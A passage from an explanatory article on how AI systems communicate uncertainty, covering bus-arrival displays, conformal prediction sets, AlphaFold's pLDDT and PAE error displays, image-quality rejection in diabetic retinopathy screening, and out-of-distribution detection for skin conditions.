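The experiment tested how people read the displays but not whether real buses would match them. The forecasts were perfectly calibrated because the program drew arrivals from the same distribution used for the display. A transit agency would have to check its own forecasts the way meteorologists check theirs for rain, for example by counting how often buses arrive before the third dot. Riders may also resist these displays. Five respondents told Kay and colleagues that they feared having to take responsibility for a wrong decision,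 since with a single prediction they could "just blame the app".

### Intervals, animation and fading colours

Intervals are the most familiar way to show a range, but people often misread what they cover. A prediction interval gives a range for one outcome, such as "this bus will probably come in 7 to 15 minutes". A confidence interval shows how precisely we know an average, such as "this bus is 3 to 4 minutes late on average", and is usually much narrower. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) cites an experiment in which 95% confidence intervals misled people more than 95% prediction intervals did. A rider who thinks the range for the average applies to today's bus will expect far too little variation.

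Animation avoids the problem by showing one possible outcome per frame. Successive frames might show the bus arriving in 9, 12 and 10 minutes. In a 2015 experiment that Kay and colleagues describe, Hullman, Resnick and Adar found that people estimated some probabilities more accurately from such animations than from error bars or violin plots, which show a distribution as a shape of varying width. But a precise estimate requires many frames, and someone hurrying to a stop may glance at the phone for only a second, so Kay and colleagues chose static dots.

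Some designers instead let a colour fade as uncertainty grows, and people seem to read the fading as doubt. Participants in *From Delays to Densities* ranked light grey as fuzzier than dark grey, and gradient fills also looked fuzzier, though changing the colour to orange made no difference. In a driving study by Jung and colleagues, showing an electric car's remaining range as a gradient reduced drivers' anxiety about running out of charge. However, people judge opacity less precisely than height or area, so they can tell from a faded edge that a prediction is uncertain but can't work out a 15% risk. In the bus study, people's estimates were least precise with stripes, which are similar to a gradient.

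### How to build a prediction set

Dots along a line can show possible arrival times because times have an order. A classifier that is unsure whether to label an image "fox", "wolf" or "dog" needs a different display, because those labels have no order. Conformal prediction turns the classifier's scores into a list of labels that contains the correct one at a rate the designer chooses. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) uses a simple version of this method.

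1. Set aside some labelled examples that played no part in training the model. Here there are 99 of these calibration cases, and the target is 90%.
2. For each one, calculate a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. With n cases and a target rate of t, find the score at position (n + 1) × t, rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.8.
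4. For a new image, include every label whose score is at most 0.8, which means every label with a model probability of at least 0.2.

If the model gives a new photograph probabilities of 0.55 for fox, 0.25 for wolf, 0.12 for dog and 0.08 for cat, the user sees "fox, wolf". If it gives fox 0.95, the user sees only "fox". A longer list means the model is less certain.

The 90% comes from counting. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places, the score is no higher than the threshold, so the list includes the correct label. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. A worse model produces longer lists, but they still contain the correct label 90% of the time.

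### Trials with people

Someone still has to choose one label from the list. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the list helps. The study assigned each of 450 people to one of three tasks: naming objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. One-third of the participants had no help, one-third always saw the model's top three labels, and one-third saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the two kinds of list to contain the right answer about equally often.

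Conformal sets led to higher accuracy than the top three labels in all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. On the emotion task, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with the top three. The sets helped most when they contained a single label. They were also shorter on average, at 1.7 to 2.5 labels, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from having fewer labels to read and how much from the set's length showing how uncertain the model was. People using the sets did not always beat the model alone. On the emotion task, the model's first guess was right 67.2% of the time, so people would have done better to accept it every time.

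Long lists are more of a problem when there are 1,000 possible labels. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) gave 600 people 16 photographs each to label. Four resembled the model's training images, and the researchers had altered the other 12 with heavy blur, snow or frost. Participants saw no prediction, the model's top guess with its probability, its top ten guesses with their probabilities, or a conformal set without probabilities.

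| Photographs | Average labels in set | Accuracy with top guess | Accuracy with top ten | Accuracy with set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, hard | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Altered, easy | 5 or 28 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Altered, hard, shorter sets | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Altered, hard, longer sets | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

Accuracy with the set fell to 52.8% on familiar hard photographs with longer sets, which averaged 51 labels. The sets did best on the hard altered images, but they look less useful when compared with no help. People without any prediction scored 23.6% on the altered images in the third row and 52.2% on those in the last, so a list of 91 labels gave no advantage. The researchers hand-picked only ten images for each group of hard photographs, so small differences between rows mean little. Over the whole experiment, accuracy was 66% with sets, 64%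 with the top ten, 63% with the top guess and 41% with no help.

The two trials' results conflict less than they seem to, because Cresswell and colleagues withheld the model's probabilities from everyone, while Zhang and colleagues showed them beside the top guesses. A set hides these probabilities, so in the fox example, fox and wolf look equally likely even though fox is more than twice as likely. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that the link between a coverage rate and what a decision maker wants is unclear. The 85% bus sentence had a similar weakness, since in both cases the designer sets one level of risk for everyone.

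Another option is to require people to choose from the set. In a study of 2,751 people and 194,407 answers, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found that participants who could pick only from the set were more accurate than those who could also choose other labels. The restriction guarantees an error whenever the right label is missing, but people who could choose other labels apparently did so too often when the set contained the right one. That result comes from images with 16 possible labels, and a hospital would have reason to hesitate before restricting doctors to a set that might omit the correct diagnosis. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) reuses the same data to study a milder option, in which a system learns when to show a set and when to let people answer without one.

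A set that contains the right label may also include poor alternatives. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared the predicted sets with the labels that several experts gave each image of cervical cells. The sets reliably included the correct label, but often also included labels that the experts considered unlikely.

### Why 90% is an average

In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, the interface showed participants the words "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of" above a list of emotions. That probability is correct on average over many comments, but not necessarily for the comment on the screen. As with calibration, a good average can hide poor results for one group. For example, if the sets contain the right label for 78 of 80 clear photographs but only 12 of 20 foggy ones, they still contain it for 90% of all the photographs.

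*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) explains that no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual case without assumptions about the data. A developer can guarantee it for groups chosen in advance by calibrating each group separately, for example with one threshold for clear photographs and another for foggy ones. This equalises coverage between the groups, but it lengthens the lists for the harder group and shortens them for the easier one. In three randomised trials, the lists raised people's accuracy more for some groups than for others, and equalising coverage widened that gap. List length affected accuracy more than coverage did, so the researchers recommend equalising length instead.

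The guarantee is also an average over the sets of calibration cases a developer might collect. With a 90% target, the long-run rate for a threshold set from 99 cases will usually fall between 83% and 95%. With 9,999 cases, the range narrows to about 89.4% to 90.6%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that clinicians may use too few calibration cases because the textbook guarantee holds for any number.

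The shortage is worse for rare and serious cases. Showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1% takes about 300 cases with no errors. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) examined whether three medical imaging settings had enough data to set such limits on errors that would lead to severely wrong actions. The data supported an overall limit of 5% in two settings and a limit of 1% in none. The datasets contained too few severe cases to support the 1% limit even if there had been no errors.

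All these rates depend on new cases resembling the calibration cases. If a camera moves from sunny streets to foggy ones, correct labels will tend to get worse scores. If 30% of them now score above 0.8, the sets will contain the right answer only 70% of the time, while the interface still displays 90%. Longer lists can reduce this drop. When Zhang and colleagues altered their photographs, the model spread its probabilities more widely, and the sets grew and typically still contained the right label about 80% of the time, against a target of 95%. But the lists grow this way only if the model becomes less confident. If it confidently mistakes a fox in fog for a dog, the user sees a short list that leaves out the fox.

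### Where the uncertainty comes from

Neither design shows the cause of the uncertainty. A wide spread of dots may reflect unpredictable traffic, an old location report from the bus or a model that has learned little about the route. A rider could get a newer location report by checking again in a minute, but that would not make the traffic more predictable. OneBusAway showed when it had last received data, and experienced riders used this to judge how far to trust a prediction. Kay and colleagues left the update time out of their new design because they thought the model should account for the age of the data. Doing so may improve the probabilities, but without the update time riders can't tell whether old data is causing the uncertainty.

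A list such as "fox, wolf" also doesn't show why the model is uncertain. The photograph may be too blurred to tell the animals apart, in which case the user can take another, or it may be clear and the model may have been trained on too few pictures of wolves. Both designs can also show only uncertainty that has been quantified, a general limit of such displays that *MetaExplorer* (2023) describes. If the animal is a jackal and the classifier has no label for jackals, every possible list is wrong, and a list with only one label will look the most certain.

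## AlphaFold's two displays of error

A predicted protein structure gives positions for thousands of atoms, whereas a bus prediction gives a single arrival time. Each part of the structure can be right while the arrangement of the parts is wrong. The AlphaFold database therefore provides a 3D model whose colours show confidence within each part, and a green grid that shows confidence in how the parts fit together.

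A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, known as residues once they are in the chain. Most chains fold into a particular shape, and finding it by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, instead predicts the shape from the order of the residues. It compares this sequence with those of related proteins and outputs 3D coordinates for every atom except hydrogen. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports results from CASP14, a blind test on structures that were not yet public. The median error in the backbone, the line of atoms that runs the length of the chain, was 0.96 ångströms (Å), against 2.8 Å for the next best method. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.

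The European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) and DeepMind developed the *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, which now offers more than 260 million free predictions. Most come from AlphaFold 2, the version entered in CASP14.

### Colours for local accuracy

AlphaFold gives every residue a pLDDT, a score from 0 to 100 that estimates how well the residue would do on the local distance difference test (lDDT). The lDDT compares a prediction with an experimental structure, using the distances from one residue to its neighbours within 15 Å. The Australian Protein Design Initiative's *Scores for assessing predicted structures* explains that the test averages the shares of those distances that the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. Suppose a residue has 20 neighbours, and the prediction gets 12 distances right to within 0.5 Å, 16 to within 1 Å, 18 to within 2 Å and all 20 to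 within 4 Å. The shares are 60%, 80%, 90% and 100%, so the residue scores 82.5.

AlphaFold learns to estimate this score from proteins with known structures. Training calculates each residue's true lDDT by comparing the prediction with the experimental structure, then adjusts a small network at the end of the model to bring its estimates closer to the true values. Some later systems train the structure prediction and the confidence estimate separately. *SimpleFold* (2025) trains the folding model first, freezes it, and then trains a module to place each residue in one of 50 score ranges.

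A pLDDT of 90 is therefore not a 90% chance that the residue is in the right place. It means that about 90% of its local distances should match, averaged over the four tolerances. The database groups the scores into four bands:

| pLDDT | Colour | Label | What it usually means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | Dark blue | Very high | Backbone and most side chains are correct |
| 70–90 | Light blue | Confident | Backbone is correct, some side chains are misplaced |
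| 50–70 | Yellow | Low | Some parts are nearly right, others meaningless |
| Below 50 | Orange | Very low | The region may have no fixed shape |

The cut-off at 90 is based on side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone and often determine what a protein can bind. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 80% of side chains pointed the right way when the score was above 90.

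### A grid for relative position

Many proteins consist of several compact, independently folding units, called domains, joined by flexible linkers. Predicted aligned error (PAE) estimates how well AlphaFold has placed one part of a protein relative to another. It is the expected error, in ångströms, in the position of residue x when the predicted and true structures are aligned on residue y. The database plots PAE as a square grid with the residues along both axes and darker green for smaller errors. The diagonal is always dark because x and y are the same residue there.

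AlphaFold calculates PAE from its internal table of relationships between pairs of residues. According to DeepMind's notes on the code, in a copy kept by the Galaxy Project, the developers fine-tuned five versions of the model to produce PAE.

An invented protein of 300 residues shows why the grid is necessary. Residues 1–140 form domain A, residues 161–300 form domain B, and a linker of 20 residues joins them. Both domains have a pLDDT of about 93, so the 3D model shows two dark blue lumps side by side, with what looks like a cleft between them. The grid has these average values:

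| Expected error in | Lined up on domain A | Lined up on domain B |
|---|---|---|
| Domain A | 2 Å | 25 Å |
| Domain B | 25 Å | 2 Å |

On screen, this appears as two dark squares on the diagonal and two pale ones off it. AlphaFold must output coordinates for every residue, so it has to put domain B somewhere, but the position means almost nothing. If the real domain B is rotated 60 degrees from its predicted position, an atom 30 Å from the hinge is 30 Å from where the model shows it. The distances inside domain B are unchanged, so its lDDT stays high and dark blue is the correct colour. A chemist who designs a drug to fit the cleft between the domains may still be targeting a gap that does not exist.

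Real entries have the same problem. EMBL-EBI's training page *PAE* describes a human DNA-damage response protein (Q14676) whose two domains look close together, although the grid shows that their placement is essentially random. *Enabling high-accuracy protein structure prediction at the proteome scale* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) shows two proteins with confident domains, but only one has a grid that is also dark between the domains. UCSF RBVI's *AlphaFold Error Estimates* gives a rule of thumb that values below 5 Å between two domains indicate confident placement.

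The website displays the colours more prominently than the PAE plot. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a redesign in which the coloured model fills the centre of the summary page and the PAE plot is in a separate tab for domains. Someone who looks only at the summary could easily miss the warning about the cleft.

### Checks against experiment

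DeepMind's own checks found that pLDDT was close to the true score on average. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues compared the two for 2.76 million residues in structures released after AlphaFold's training data ended. The line of best fit was

true score = 0.967 × pLDDT + 1.9

so residues given 90 scored about 89, and residues given 50 scored about 50. The correlation was 0.73, which means that pLDDT accounted for only about half of the variation between residues. Jumper and colleagues found a similar correlation of 0.76 for whole chains. These comparisons cover only residues that experimenters could locate, since a part too mobile to show up in an experiment has no true position to compare.

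Users usually care more about distances than about lDDT. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) measured how far predicted residues were from their positions in crystal structures. As a baseline for variation, they also compared pairs of crystal structures of the same protein, packed differently in the crystal.

| pLDDT | Median error | Off by more than 2 Å |
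|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Pairs of crystal structures | 0.3 Å | 5% |

AlphaFold's confidence score ranks residues well, but one in ten dark blue (highest-confidence) residues was off by more than 2 Å, about the width of an atom. If errors were independent, a drug pocket lined by ten dark blue residues would have all ten within 2 Å only 35% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because a shifted domain moves many residues together.

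Terwilliger and colleagues laid each whole prediction over the experimental structure, so the 10% also reflects bending and shifted domains. pLDDT does not measure these, so the figure doesn't mean that it is badly calibrated. Distances between atoms 4 to 8 Å apart were typically wrong by 0.1 Å, and distances of about 50 Å by 0.7 Å. When the researchers smoothly warped the predictions to remove the bending and shifts, the median difference per protein fell from 1.0 to 0.4 Å, which matched the figure for pairs of crystal structures after warping.

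Some errors were local, however. In one protein, a dark blue stretch of six residues had the wrong backbone. The team also checked side chains against 102 electron density maps, which show where the atoms in a crystal are. They had calculated these maps without using the published structures. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% of side chains differed clearly from the published structure, and 7% were incompatible with the map. For pairs of crystal structures, the incompatible share was 2%. Among 733 functionally important residues that the original papers had discussed by name, it was also 7%.

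This sample was easier than the database as a whole. Dark blue residues made up 86% of the sample, compared with 36% of the human proteome, the full set of human proteins. Only 2% of the sample's residues scored below 70, so the error rates for the lower bands are less certain.

### AlphaFold 3 and later audits

AlphaFold 3 models proteins together with other molecules and gives each atom a pLDDT. Its scores are sometimes higher than AlphaFold 2's when they probably shouldn't be. *Folding the unfoldable 2* ran both on spurious sequences, which databases had listed as proteins by mistake. For sequences of up to 50 residues, the average pLDDT rose from 71 with AlphaFold 2 to 81 with AlphaFold 3, well inside the "confident" band. Some of these scores may be right, since a short chain can form a simple helix whether or not it is a real protein. A model coloured blue for high pLDDT is therefore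 not evidence that the protein exists.

Protein designers use the scores to decide which invented proteins to make. *Evaluating zero‐shot prediction of monomeric protein design success* found that AlphaFold 3's pLDDT separated successful designs from failures with an AUROC of only 0.60, where guessing would score 0.5. ESMFold, a rival system, scored 0.72. A design can fail for reasons other than its shape, so this tests a common use of pLDDT rather than its accuracy.

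For complexes of several proteins, users rely on other scores from the same model. Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson (2026) found in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* that these scores rank predictions well but were never meant as probabilities. They converted each score into the observed chance that the contact surface between the proteins meets a chosen quality standard. The conversion improves calibration, but it keeps the predictions in the same order and so doesn't improve discrimination, as with relabelling the chatbot's 90% in the first section.

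### When orange is the right answer

Low scores have two main causes, according to EMBL-EBI's *pLDDT*. The region may be disordered, meaning that it has no fixed shape, or it may have a fixed shape that AlphaFold lacks the information to predict. The region usually appears orange in both cases. More data might fix the second problem, but a better model would not raise the score of a disordered region.

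Disorder explains much of the orange in human proteins. About 42% of the residues in the human predictions score below 70, and Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that 37–50% of the human proteome is disordered. They tested low pLDDT as a detector of disorder and obtained an AUROC of 0.897, competitive with the best specialised tools. But some low-scoring regions take a fixed shape only when they bind another protein, and others are failed predictions. The database now supplies the related sequences that AlphaFold used. If there are only a few, a lack of information is a more likely cause of the low score.

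AlphaFold draws a shape even for disordered regions. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* (2025) sorted the low-scoring parts of human predictions by whether they touch the rest of the protein and whether their geometry is physically possible. "Barbed wire" consists of wide loops with impossible bond angles. Its coordinates have no predictive value, but few users would mistake it for a real structure. "Pseudostructure" is easier to mistake for one, because the database's viewer draws much of it as the neat ribbons that biologists associate with helices and strands, although it lacks most of the bonds that hold real ones together.

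"Near-predictive" regions, by contrast, look like normal folded protein and can be almost correct. The prediction for one part of the machinery that starts protein synthesis is mostly yellow and orange, yet it closely matches a structure found by electron microscopy. Such confirmation is rare, because only 35 of 551 predictions with a long near-predictive stretch had an experimental structure that covered much of the low-scoring part. Barbed wire mostly scores below 50 and near-predictive regions mostly score above it, but pseudostructure scores anywhere from 20 to 70. Colour alone can't identify pseudostructure, so the researchers released a tool that does.

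### What neither display covers

Both scores apply to a single predicted shape, but many proteins have more than one. 4E-BP2 is disordered on its own and forms a helix when it binds its partner. EMBL-EBI notes that AlphaFold 2 predicts the helix with high confidence, and that the bound structure was in its training data. The blue helix is correct only for the bound protein, and neither the colours nor the grid shows which state is displayed. Terwilliger and colleagues point out that AlphaFold 2 also doesn't account for drugs, metal ions or chemical changes to the protein.

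A protein's pLDDT also doesn't indicate how well AlphaFold 3 predicts what a mutation does to the protein's shape. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) found that predicted and measured changes agreed about equally well at every level of pLDDT. Keeping only proteins that scored at least 90, which are shown in dark blue, did not improve the agreement.

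### What users need to learn

The two errors are worth displaying separately because users can act on each one. A low pLDDT is a reason to leave a region out or test it for disorder. A high PAE between two confidently predicted domains means a user can still study each domain but should ignore their predicted relative position. A single overall score would either understate confidence in the domains or hide the uncertainty about their arrangement. Averaging pLDDT across a protein has a similar fault. If 80% of the residues score 95 and 20% score 40, the mean is 84, which wrongly suggests that the whole structure is reliable.

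Some published papers depart from the database's conventions. *Computational modelling of the equine arteritis virus GP5/M Dimer* shows high confidence in red and low confidence in blue, the reverse of the usual scheme, probably because structure files store pLDDT in a field that normally holds a measure of blur, where high values mean less certainty. *Structural bioinformatic studies of eight integral transmembrane NADPH oxidases* calls the yellow band "moderate" where the database calls it "low", and its final models leave out the low-scoring loops for clarity. Printing the colour key beside every exported picture would prevent confusion over reversed colours, but users also need practice with the grid. EMBL-EBI's course has exercises in which learners interpret a plot and then check their reading.

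Users need even more training to interpret the scores for complexes. The database added thousands of viral complexes in September 2026, and an EMBL-EBI webinar that month, *Confidence metrics used in the AlphaFold Database multimers*, spent 45 minutes on pLDDT, PAE and five other scores. One of the five, ipTM, can mislead when the proteins have disordered regions, even if the contact between them is well predicted. Specialists may want all seven scores, but a biologist deciding whether a predicted contact is worth an experiment would probably get more use from the kind of probability that Sagadinov and colleagues calculate, provided the complex resembles those they used for calibration.

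## Eye and skin images that a system should not judge

AlphaFold outputs a structure for every protein, however little information it has. Some medical imaging systems can return no diagnosis, and not only when their confidence is low. A photograph of the eye may be too blurred to show signs of disease. The system is then missing input, which a better photograph can often supply. A sharp photograph of the skin may show a disease for which the classifier has no label. Retaking the photograph would not help in this case, because the input is out-of-distribution.

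### Rejecting poor photographs of the eye

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina, and it can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to detect the condition from photographs. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image.

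IDx-DR uses separate algorithms for image quality and diagnosis. The first checks that four photographs cover the right parts of the retina and have adequate focus, colour and exposure. If they pass, the second searches them for signs of damage. The result is "detected" (more than mild disease), "not detected" or "insufficient quality".

In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018), Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested IDx-DR on 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary care sites. The staff who operated it had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider images with another camera, and readers at a specialist centre graded them without seeing the AI's results. The system's maker paid for the trial but had no access to the results until the data were final.

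The system detected disease in 173 of the 198 people who had it, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't, a specificity of 89.5%. The published headline figures of 87.2% and 90.7% come from a statistical model, which corrects the specificity, but not the sensitivity, for the extra high-risk patients the researchers recruited partway through. The AI gave a diagnosis for 819 (96.1%) of the 852 people with a complete expert grading.

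The 96.1% figure includes results from repeat attempts. After a rejection, the operator could retake the photographs, for up to three attempts in total, then give the patient eye drops to widen the pupils and try up to three more times. About 35% of participants needed at least one retry, and 24% needed the drops.

### Rejected images in Thai clinics

Google tested a similar system in Thailand, which had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. The nurses normally sent photographs to a distant specialist, whose answer could take weeks. The AI could in principle give an answer in under ten minutes.

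However, it rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject images below a quality threshold, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. This rate can't be compared with the 4% in the IDx-DR trial, which counts patients who still had no result after retakes and eye drops.

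Patients whose images the system rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses spent time retaking or editing photographs, sometimes without success. They were especially frustrated when they thought a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye. Beede and colleagues report that doctors often dismissed the nurses' own readings, and some nurses had hoped the system would support them. Slow internet connections added to the delays, and one nurse said that only ten patients were screened in the first two hours of a morning.

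*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how the researchers changed the procedure during the study. The AI still rejected ungradable images, but eye specialists began reviewing them alongside the patient's medical records, instead of the system automatically sending those patients to an ophthalmologist.

### How leaving out rejected images changes accuracy

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease. The system rejects the photographs of 200 people, including 30 with the disease. Among the other 800, it detects 63 of the 70 who have the disease and clears 657 of the 730 who don't. The clinic can truthfully report 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity for gradable images, but the figures change when the rejected patients are included. The table shows the same calculation for IDx-DR, which rejected 33 people, 10 of whom had the disease.

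| How rejected patients count | Example: sensitivity | Example: specificity | IDx-DR: sensitivity | IDx-DR: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 90% | 90% | 87.4% | 89.5% |
| As failures to detect or clear | 63% | 73% | 83.2% | 86.3% |
| As referrals to a specialist | 93% | 73% | 88.0% | 86.3% |

The relevant row depends on what happens to the rejected patients. If nobody follows them up, 37 of the 100 people with the disease in the example go undetected. If the clinic refers them all, only seven go undetected, but 336 people have to see a specialist instead of 136, and 243 of those 336 are healthy.

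Studies often leave out patients whose images cannot be graded. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (Rahmati, Smith and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found nearly 31 studies of AI eye screening had excluded ungradable images from their results. A later trial of the Thai system, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, excluded people whose eyes could not be photographed at all. It reported 91.4% sensitivity and 95.4% specificity for sight-threatening disease, according to the review *Effectiveness of AI-Based Tools in Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy*. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026) reports that the system rejected between 8% and 39% of images in that trial.

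People with ungradable photographs were also older than other patients in *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland*, with an average age of 72. Of 3,567 people whose first photographs were ungradable, 62% had no retinopathy at their next screening, 10% had some, and 28% had ungradable photographs again. The Thai nurses were therefore probably right that many rejected patients were healthy, but a programme that assumed all of them were healthy would miss disease.

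A quality check can also be too lenient. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, a study in India, human graders could not grade 50 of 686 eyes, 21 of which had cataracts (clouding of the lens). The AI rejected only four of the 50 and gave results for the other 46. Some of those results may have been correct, but there were no human grades to check them against. A clinic that looked only at the AI's 99.5% gradability might wrongly conclude that it had solved the Thai problem.

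### Why an unfamiliar image can get a high probability

A quality check would pass a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar skin disease. The classifier would then have to choose from the labels it has, and the way it calculates probabilities can make a poor match look like a good one. It first gives each label a score, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%:

p(label) = exp(score for that label) / Σ exp(score for each label)

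Suppose the only labels are eczema, acne and psoriasis. A typical photograph of eczema gets scores of 4, 1 and 0, which convert to a 94% probability of eczema. A photograph of some other disease gets −4, −7 and −8, so it matches none of the labels well. But the formula sets aside no probability for "none of these" and depends only on the differences between scores, which are the same for both photographs, so the result is again 94% eczema.

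Training doesn't necessarily prevent this. The classifier is trained to tell eczema from acne and psoriasis, so it can use any feature that separates them, even one that eczema shares with many diseases outside the training data. An unfamiliar disease with that feature can get a high score for eczema as well as a high probability.

### How detectors look for unfamiliar images

The simplest detector flags an image if the top label's probability falls below a threshold. This often works because unfamiliar images often produce more evenly spread probabilities, but it would miss the 94% example. *MARVEL* (Anudeep and Sundaresan, 2026) describes alternatives that use the scores before they are converted to probabilities. One adds up the exponentials of all the scores and takes the logarithm of the sum. The result is about 4.1 for the eczema photograph and −3.9 for the unfamiliar one, so a threshold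 of zero would separate them.

Distance-based methods use an image's features, the numbers that the network calculates before it scores the labels. The Mahalanobis method records the average features of each known condition and how much the features vary among the training images. It then measures how far a new image is from the nearest condition, relative to that variation. A difference of 5 units counts as a distance of 5 if the feature normally varies by 1 unit, but only 0.5 if it normally varies by 10. Another method measures the distance to a nearby training image, such as the tenth nearest.

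An ensemble combines several classifiers trained separately, for example from different random starting points. Given an unfamiliar image, each may be confident in a different label. If three classifiers give 95% to eczema, acne and psoriasis respectively, and each splits the rest evenly between the other two labels, each label averages about 33%, so the maximum probability is low enough to flag the image. This method fails when all the classifiers make the same mistake.

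Developers who have some examples of unfamiliar images can also train a classifier to recognise them. They might add an "other" label and hope that the classifier applies it to images of diseases that were not among the examples too.

### A test on rare skin conditions

*Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) compared these approaches on photographs that medical assistants had taken with ordinary digital cameras. The classifier had to recognise 26 common conditions, which made up about 80% of cases in an earlier version of the dataset. Another 199 conditions were too rare for it to learn individually. The researchers divided these into separate groups for training, tuning and testing, so the 65 rare conditions in the test were new to every method.

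| Method | Rare conditions used in training | AUROC for rare versus common | Accuracy on common conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0 | 0.68 | 69% |
| Maximum probability | 0 | 0.72 | 69% |
| One label for "other" | 68 | 0.76 | 73% |
| A label for each rare condition | 68 | 0.79 | 74% |
| Mixed ensemble of five models | 68 | 0.83 | 76% |

The Mahalanobis method probably did worst because it had too little data. It used 512 features, so describing how they vary together took about 260,000 numbers, but some of the common conditions had only around 100 cases.

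The fourth method gives each of the 68 rare training conditions its own label and adds their probabilities into a single score for "unfamiliar". Its training also rewards the model for distinguishing rare conditions as a group from common ones. The rare conditions in the test were all absent from training, but they still tended to raise the score. Performance improved steadily as the researchers added more rare conditions to the training data and had not levelled off at 68.

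Ensembles helped more when their members differed. Combining five copies of the best single model, with different random starting values in their last layers, raised AUROC from 0.79 to 0.82. Mixing models first trained on everyday photographs with models first trained on unlabelled skin photographs raised it to 0.83.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.83 still makes many errors. It might flag 60% of rare cases and 15% of common ones. Among 1,000 patients, 200 with rare conditions, it would flag 120 rare cases and 120 common ones, and miss 80 rare ones. Half the flagged patients would have a condition that the classifier was trained to recognize, so a flag should not be presented to patients as a sign that they have a rare disease.

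### Newer methods and a blind spot

More recent methods have scored higher, but on different images. The method in *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reached an AUROC of 0.86 on the ISIC-4 set of skin images, but only 0.73 on the Skin40 set. Roy and colleagues pointed out that images in the ISIC collection are easier because clinics take them with a special magnifying device, under good light and with little background. So the 0.86 is not clear evidence of progress over the 0.83 that Roy and colleagues reported.

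Anudeep and Sundaresan address the related problem of detectors confusing rare diseases the classifier has learned with diseases it has never seen. Their system combines classifiers that specialise in common or rare conditions with a separate model that only decides whether an image is familiar. At the threshold that correctly identifies 95% of positives, it reduced the average false-positive rate by 8% for retinal images, 13% for skin images and 37% for tissue samples, compared with leading methods.

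Detectors can also miss obvious differences from the training images. Doctors sometimes mark skin with ink before photographing it. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained a skin classifier on images without ink and tested whether detectors flagged images with it. The Mahalanobis method's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black, although black ink looks less like the reddish skin lesions in the training images. Most of the 40 methods tested did worse when the added object was a different colour from the part of the image that mattered for the diagnosis. To rule out other differences between the photographs as the cause, the researchers digitally recoloured the colour charts that appear in some images.

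Their explanation is that colour changes tend to affect features that already vary widely in the training images. The Mahalanobis method discounts shifts in these features. In one case, a shift of 5 units counted as only 0.5. Removing the colour-sensitive features reduced the problem for several methods. A hospital that tests a detector only with red ink could easily overestimate how well it handles other markings.

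### Messages that tell the user what to do

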